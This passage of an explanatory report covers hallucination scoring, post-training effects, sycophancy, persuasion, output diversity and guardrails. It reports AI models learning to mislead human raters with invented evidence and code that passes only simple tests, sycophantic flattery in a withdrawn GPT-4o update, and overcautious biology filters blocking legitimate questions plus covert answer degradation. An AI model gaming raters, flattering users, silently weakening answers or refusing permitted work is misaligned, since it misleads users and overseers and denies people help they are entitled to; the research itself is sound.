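| 90% | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2.) Giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentives. At a threshold of 75%, abstaining earns 0.75 and answering earns 0.6 on average, so the model should again abstain.

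### Telling the model the penalty

Exams have long included such penalties, as in India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose what they call an open rubric, which states the penalty in the question itself. A model can't adjust its caution to a penalty that isn't stated, so a model that guesses readily will do better on some tests and a more cautious one will do better on others. If every question states the penalty, the same model can do well on all the tests. They want developers to add open rubrics to the tests that already dominate leaderboards, because new tests of hallucination tend to attract little attention.

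Telling the two OpenAI models to make their best guess reversed their ranking on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower under ordinary grading because it more often declined to answer, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

The researchers also tested whether an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. In February 2026, they ran four leading models on SimpleQA with and without this check, and each cell below gives the score without it and then with it:

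| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy, although it reduced errors. It raised every model's score under the open rubric. However, the version with no penalty used a different check, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. With a penalty of 1 that the question didn't mention, the original check still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Most of the incentive to be cautious therefore came from the penalty. Disclosing the penalty had a separate benefit, raising GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18.

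With error penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. They guessed too often even though they were told the penalty. A better scoring rule won't be enough if a model can't accurately estimate its chance of being right.

The evidence that leaderboards cause hallucination is indirect. Kalai and colleagues show that popular tests reward guessing and that models guess, but they did not train the same model under two scoring rules to see whether its behavior changed. They also acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they want an answer to be. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

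### What post-training does to confidence

The classic evidence on calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning mostly rewards choosing the right answer, whatever probability the model gave it. Preference training had also reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so the same post-training could make a model more truthful while making its probabilities less informative.

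Newer models were still badly calibrated when they stated their confidence in words. In June 2025, no model on the leaderboard of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, had reached 30% accuracy, and most had calibration errors above 70%. Calibration error doesn't measure hallucination directly, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A model that always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated if all its answers were wrong and would have the worst possible score if they were all right.

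Recent work has found that post-training can also teach a model new falsehoods. Developers commonly reward a reasoning model only for its final answer. That works well in mathematics, where a model can try a wrong approach, notice the mistake and recover. On a factual question, a wrong approach may be a false statement about the world, and the reward strengthens it along with the correct answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that correctly names Mount Everest after placing it in Arizona.

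Researchers trained six open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on 3,609 questions from each of two sets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge that the models had probably seen before. QuALITY covers articles and short books, which the researchers first taught to the models as new material. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, picked out false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers and turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood and three plausible alternatives as options. The researchers then compared how often the models chose each falsehood before and after the training step that rewarded it.

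After being rewarded for these falsehoods, the models chose them 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 0.17 points for falsehoods they had produced on questions outside the training set. The effect was stronger on new material (5.66 points) than on general knowledge (4.01), and it was also stronger on hard questions. The models became 7.23% less likely to abstain when asked about a falsehood they had been rewarded for.

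Retracting a false statement made almost no difference. For each of the six models, the scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by at most 0.18 points. So a model can correct itself in its reasoning and still learn the error.

A gain of 5 points is small for any one falsehood, although between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a falsehood. But recognizing a statement in a multiple-choice question is easier than producing it unprompted. The options also set the falsehood against distractors, so a higher score doesn't show that the model would now choose it over the truth. Atmakuru and Goyal partly address the first concern by measuring the probability the model assigned to the false statements as free text, which also rose sharply after the reward.

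The result adds to Gekhman and colleagues' finding that invented intermediate facts in a model's reasoning are associated with wrong final answers. Even if a correct answer does the user no harm, its reasoning may leave an error in the model. Grading the facts in the reasoning might prevent this, but would require a reliable way to check them at scale.

### Rewarding answers that contain no errors

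Training can also reduce hallucination by rewarding only answers that contain no errors. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) call their method binary retrieval-augmented reward. They collected up to ten relevant web pages for each of a set of real user requests. During training, the model wrote an answer, the software retrieved the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and a second model checked the answer against them for contradictions. The reward was 1 if the second model found none and 0 if it found any.

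They trained two versions of Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Before training, 61.9% of the claims in the larger model's long answers were false, and training reduced that rate by 39.3%. The number of correct claims hardly changed, so the model had not simply learned to write less. When it was allowed to answer "I don't know" to short questions, it gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When told to guess, it was about as accurate as before training.

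Partial credit worked less well than all-or-nothing scoring. A reward based on the share of correct claims reduced false claims in the smaller model by 29.1%, compared with 43.0% for the all-or-nothing reward. In the larger model, it also lowered the score on a test of general helpfulness by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. Chen and colleagues explain that a model can earn partial credit through changes in style that raise the checker's score, which is harder to do under all-or-nothing scoring.

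The reward tests only whether the passages contradict an answer, not whether they fully support it. An invented detail that no passage contradicts therefore still earns 1, as does "I don't know". In the scheme that gives t points for abstaining, this reward in effect sets t at 1, whereas ordinary accuracy sets it at 0. By itself, the reward would favor a model that never answered. A separate penalty for moving too far from the original model, which already tended to answer, prevents this. The researchers also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so the finding that other skills survived partly reflects this stopping rule.

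Even so, the experiment provides some direct evidence, which the argument about leaderboards lacks. When the experiment changed what the reward penalized, the same models guessed less. It doesn't show how well the method works on much larger models, which have more knowledge to recall.

### How AA-Omniscience scores guessing

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that separates a model's knowledge from its willingness to guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy, the hallucination rate (which treats partial answers like abstentions) and a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the net score, a wrong answer subtracts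 as much as a correct one adds, so guessing raises the expected score when the model has a more than 50% chance of being right.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By autumn 2026, the leading models differed widely in how often they guessed. The rates below for the Claude Opus and Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in late October, and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November.

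| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | At most about 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | About 57% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | At most about 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | At most about 68% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | At most about 66% |

The figures for Fable 5.2 come from its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67, which imply that it answered 12% of questions incorrectly and left about 9% without a full answer. The upper limits on the other models' accuracy come from the leaderboard, where Fable 5.2 holds the top three places on net score at different effort settings, the lowest at 64. If Gemini 4 Argon answered more than about 66% of questions correctly with so few errors, it would be in the top three. These limits assume that the October rates come from the current set of questions, and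 the actual accuracies may be well below the limits.

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. A model that small can reach such a rate only by declining nearly every question it can't answer. The rate can also vary with the effort setting, so a comparison that leaves out the setting can mislead. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

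Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and 12 wrong. A hypothetical model that got 60 right and had Argon's hallucination rate would give fewer than two wrong answers. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the hypothetical model about 58. If each wrong answer loses three points instead, the scores are 43 and about 55. Someone looking for ideas to check might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2, while someone who can't check the answers might prefer the model that makes fewer errors.

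Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026, so scores from before and after are not directly comparable. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which left 3,000 and lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the old set correctly and Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the harder set correctly, so the 12-point difference probably understates the improvement.

Hallucination rates should change less than accuracy, because they ignore correct answers. If a model gets 60 questions right, 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 50%. Removing 40 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 60% to 33% but leaves its hallucination rate at 50%. But some models had missed some of the removed questions, so the two versions aren't strictly comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate on the old set, at maximum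 effort, fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the new set may reflect more guessing, different questions or both.

Memorized test questions don't seem to distort the results much. When version 1.1 launched, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public questions with their net scores on questions it keeps private. The averages differed by 0.2 points.

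Artificial Analysis has also built the benchmark into its general ranking, the Intelligence Index, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. But because of how the hallucination rate is calculated, a model at the top of the table can lose points by answering more questions correctly. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining, the accuracy part of its index would rise by 0.10 points. Its 12 wrong answers per hundred would then make up 60% of the questions it hadn't got right, up from 57%, and the hallucination part would fall by 0.14 points. Its overall score would drop by about 0.04 points, even though it made no more errors.

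## How does training on human approval change what a model says?

Preference training makes a model give more of the kinds of answers raters like. Raters usually prefer correct answers, but they also tend to prefer answers that agree with them or sound convincing, and the training strengthens all three qualities. The best-known side effect is sycophancy, which means shifting an answer toward what the user appears to believe or want to hear.

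Developers have a good reason to train models on human approval, because it can make a model more likely to give the better answers it has already learned. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

### The mathematics of preference training

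In the standard method, a model writes two answers to the same question and a rater picks one. A separate reward model learns to give every answer a score, r, that predicts such choices. It usually relies on an assumption called the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater's choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

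Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. The formula has no term for truth, so being true raises an answer's score only to the extent that raters notice and care.

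The developer then trains the language model to maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from where it started. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of log(new probability / starting probability). The number β sets the price of moving. Without this penalty, the model could collapse into giving only its highest-scoring answer, or drift toward strange text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The best possible solution is

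new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model has a 20% chance of agreeing and an 80% chance of correcting the user. Raters' taste for agreement adds 1 point of reward, and β is 0.5. The agreeing answer gets a weight of 0.2 × exp(1/0.5), or 1.48, and the correction keeps its weight of 0.80. The chance of agreeing becomes 1.48/2.28, about 65%. Training stops there because agreeing more often would cost more in the penalty than it would gain in reward:

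| Chance of agreeing | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (starting model) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In this example, raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, and this moderate bias can more than triple the model's rate of agreement. With β at 0.25, the same bias would raise the rate to 93%.

Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the solution so that developers can train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO has the same target as training with a reward model, so a bias in the comparisons has the same effect.

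### When raters reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the method above.) Light training increases agreement if the starting model's agreeing answers score higher on average than its corrections. With heavy training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise agreement even if the average one scores poorly. A model that is already sure of the facts changes little. If the model in the example had started with a 1% chance of agreeing, it would have ended at about 7%.

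To test how often reward models favor agreement, researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

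They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the others. The same procedure therefore makes answers more candid where raters reward candor. In the worked example, giving the extra point to the correction would cut agreement from 20% to about 3%.

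The preference-trained model that Shapira and colleagues examined was more sycophantic than the version before that training, even though the reward favored correction on most questions. The worked example suggests this may be because a model that seldom agrees can increase its agreement rate by more than it can reduce it. If agreement rises from 20% to 65% on 35% of questions and falls from 20% to 3% on the rest, the overall rate still goes up by about 5 points.

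Raters may favor agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, but they did not test this. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 1 point would return agreement to 20%. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result as little as possible. This method requires software that reliably recognizes agreement, but users often imply a belief without stating it.

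### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

ChatGPT users can rate answers to their own questions by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the reward for an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and realized by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

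The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up data probably made the sycophancy worse. The company gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

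OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The update generally did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users. OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to help decide whether to release it, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with hallucination, deception or personality block a release, even when users like the model.

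### Errors that raters don't notice

Preference training can also produce errors that look correct, which are harder to catch than the flattery many users noticed in the GPT-4o update. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions on passages roughly 5,000 tokens long. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Raters, who could see the passage, then had three minutes to decide whether the model was right.

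One version of the reward came from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. After the model was trained on this reward, raters approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, although its accuracy barely improved. Wen and colleagues found that on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% afterward. The model had learned to pick out or invent favorable evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

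The same thing happened with computer programs. Student programmers in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a second model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. It learned to write less readable programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The share of programs that raters approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, and the share they misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

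Both models were small and are now old, and raters with more time would have caught more errors. But the models learned to mislead people because their reward came from quick human judgments, not because deception itself was rewarded. Someone skimming a chatbot's answer judges it in much the same way.

### Training models to sound warmer

Developers also train models to be friendly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) tested whether a warmer style makes answers less accurate. The researchers took 3,667 responses from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to be more empathetic, informal and validating, while keeping its meaning and facts. They then retrained two Llama models, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten responses. No raters were involved, so any loss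 of accuracy came from imitating a warm style rather than from a reward for agreement.

The researchers tested the original and warm versions on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They asked each question by itself and then added a statement about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or how much was at stake. They also repeated every question with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. On average, the warm models made more errors in all of these conditions:

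| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and admiration for, or deference to, the model | 5.2 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract reports a larger increase of 10 to 30 percentage points. The averages reach the bottom of that range only when the user expresses sadness or a false belief, so the higher figures presumably come from the worst-affected models and conditions. Still, the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the extra 7.4 points raised them by about 60% on average. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief.

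The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* describes how two versions of a model answered when asked whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that several declassified US documents supported the idea that he escaped.

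Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise, unemotional "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap in error rate between them and the originals only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

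Developers also train models on example answers in a chosen style, as the experiment did, and small companies building companionship apps may do little more. Large developers usually add several rounds of reinforcement learning, which can reward accuracy and warmth together, so their models may avoid much of the loss of accuracy. Messages that combine a factual question with personal distress may also be rare. However, the experiment's training conversations covered ordinary subjects, and a companionship app might use more intimate ones, with stronger effects. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also caused errors, though fewer and less consistently. All five models date from 2024, so the study is better evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy than of how often current assistants make mistakes.

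### Training for persuasion

A reward can also be based on changes in people's opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with each position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers checked the models' factual claims using another model with web search, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

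The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training on Llama models. In one, the model learned to imitate persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the other, a reward model learned to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the software generated at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. The table also compares two releases of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training.

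| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Training the models to imitate persuasive material made them more accurate, so such training doesn't have to spread falsehoods. Accuracy fell when the software chose replies for their effect on the listener. The change in GPT-4o was much larger, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about its post-training to show which part caused it.

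Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Making many claims also seems to have led to the errors. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. False claims didn't seem to persuade people by themselves. Telling a Llama model to make up information produced more false claims but no significant gain in persuasion. A reader who takes many specific facts as a sign of reliability may therefore trust the less accurate answer.

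### Fewer different answers

Post-training narrows the range of answers a model gives, which is a drawback for a researcher who wants alternatives. The formula for preference training predicts this narrowing only if raters prefer some valid answers to others. Suppose an odd experimental result has three plausible explanations, which the starting model gives 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If raters like them all equally, the proportions stay the same. If the first, most familiar explanation scores 1 point higher than the others and β is 0.5, the proportions become 88%, 7% and 5%. A researcher who asked ten times would have an 89% chance of seeing the least common explanation before the training, but only about 39% after it.

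Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the narrowing in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each question across 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The "Instruct" version, which started from a partly trained Think model, learned from a wider range of sources. A third group of models was trained without example answers or preference training.

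| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Training on human approval is only part of the reason answers become less varied. In both the Think and Instruct versions, training on example answers removed more variety than preference training did. Preference training removed little from Think because little was left. The wording of the answers often became more varied even as their meanings grew more alike, so a user who asks the same question several times may think the answers differ more than they do.

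Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Correct answers becoming more alike accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one set of programming problems, 57 to 64% on mathematics problems, and 83% on tasks with strict formatting instructions.

Training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers while making its knowledge more usable. On a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model got 56% right on a single try, but it solved nearly all of them at least once in 16 tries. The finished Think model got 93% right on a single try. That is a clear improvement for most users, but it makes repeated answers less informative. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, because that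 answer tended to be the misconception.

The Olmo 3 versions in this study had 7 billion parameters, and larger models may lose even more variety in their answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that variety increased with model size among pretrained models but decreased with size among post-trained ones. Adding more post-training examples reduced variety further. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that even the strongest models often give the same few standard answers to questions with many valid ones.

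Switching to another company's model may not add much variety, because earlier research cited by Karouzos and colleagues found very similar answers across many families of models. Giving a model retrieved documents is more promising. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that doing so increased the variety of information in its answers, and that newer models generally offered more variety than older ones. But every system in the study offered less variety than a basic web search. On topics about particular countries, the models' own knowledge also matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language, so a researcher who relies on a model alone may miss what people in that country have written about it.

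## What do guardrails withhold, and at what cost?

A guardrail is a trained habit or a separate filter that makes a system refuse, shorten or redirect an answer. Developers build guardrails to keep dangerous knowledge from people who might misuse it, and China's government also requires them for political subjects. Both kinds also withhold answers from many people who have ordinary reasons for asking.

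### Forms of withholding

Systems withhold information in five main ways:

- Refusal: the model declines to help, usually with a reason.
- Blocking: separate software stops the question or the answer. When Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 questions on sensitive subjects, a few produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk" and others an empty reply.
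- Redirection: the system sends the user elsewhere, as Gemini did in 2024 when it pointed voters to Google Search.
- Partial answers: the model gives only general information, or adds so many qualifications that little help is left.
- Silent omission: the answer looks complete, but the system has left something out or deliberately made it worse.

A user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, but an omission gives no such warning. To notice that a fact is missing, the user has to know it already or compare the answer with another source, and most people ask because they don't know. Omissions are also hard to study, because even the user may not see them. Only the user who receives a refusal sees it, whereas researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*.

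Anthropic used silent withholding when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. If the system detected a request for help building large AI models, it weakened the answer without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the disclosure from the 319-page system card, Anthropic's report on its safety work. The methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and adding a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

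Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, calling the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the restriction visible. In a statement that Willison also quotes, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it and it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests.

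Secrecy therefore had a benefit. But nobody could tell whether a poor answer was part of the 0.03%, so anyone who worked on AI had a reason to distrust every poor answer. They knew about the restriction only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

### Why broad knowledge is a risk

A model that can connect scattered medical papers can also connect findings for someone who wants to do harm, and explain them if that person couldn't understand the original papers. Much of this knowledge is already public, so the risk from a model is what it adds, which researchers call uplift. A controlled study measures uplift by giving similar people the same task, some with the model and some with only a search engine, and comparing how far they get. Without the search-engine group, the study would count information that was already easy to find as uplift. The baseline also rises over time, because people with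 a search engine can now use older, weaker models too.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious person "significant uplift", meaning capabilities they could not find elsewhere. The post gives no figures for this. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, describes how the company tested the next version. Experts tried to obtain harmful help, automated tests scored the answers, and a tabletop exercise paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts to see whether the models could match human specialists. The new version was more capable than Fable 5 but fell short of the company's next risk tier. A model that matched a specialist could greatly help someone who has no access to one, but the exercise doesn't measure how much an amateur would achieve with the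 model, or how much of that they could have achieved without it.

Biology is hard to police because harmless and harmful work can look the same. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers know this and present dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so a filter can't simply trust the purpose a user gives.

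### One model with two sets of guardrails

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is the clearest evidence that guardrails limit a model's answers and not its knowledge. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

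On most tasks the safeguards make no difference. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap between Fable and Mythos, where the company reports separate scores, to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The gap was wider in September on a coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The missing points result from curation, which is any deliberate choice by a developer or operator that shapes answers after pretraining. Readers therefore can't tell from an unhelpful reply about a protein whether Fable knows the answer.

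Restricting one model doesn't keep a capability rare for long. On a test of designing proteins to bind a chosen target, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, while Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic recommends for most work, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Anthropic therefore has to put safeguards on its ordinary models too, and its verification program for security teams now covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 along with Mythos.

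Tiered access of this kind lets a developer judge the person as well as the question, which helps when a vaccine researcher and an attacker would ask the same thing. But vetting is slow. When Fable 5 came out, Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus models while the company and the US government set up a program for them. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organizations. Mythos users also have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. A student or freelance writer with a legitimate question also has less to show a verification program than a drug company does.

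### Legitimate questions that Fable blocked

The main biology guardrail on Fable is a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects requests and answers in restricted areas. Anthropic writes rules about what to allow, then trains the classifier on examples based on those rules. When the classifier flags something, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic designed it to flag harmful requests, dual-use requests (which could serve good or bad ends) and a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless.

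At launch, that margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the burden was very uneven, since a biologist would have encountered them all day and a lawyer might never have. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". It argued that a broad filter let everyone else use the model immediately, whereas waiting for a precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

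On August 7, Anthropic announced that a rewritten classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. If the old classifier stopped nearly every biology question, and users still ask the same mix of questions, about 15 in 100 biology questions still go to the weaker model. These include questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users had seen sessions stop partway through a task.

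The security safeguards changed in September. Anthropic told programmers to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5. Part of that reduction came from a more permissive rule that now lets Fable look for software vulnerabilities but not write code that exploits them. The 60% figure doesn't separate the effect of allowing more requests from the effect of any improvement in the filter's accuracy.

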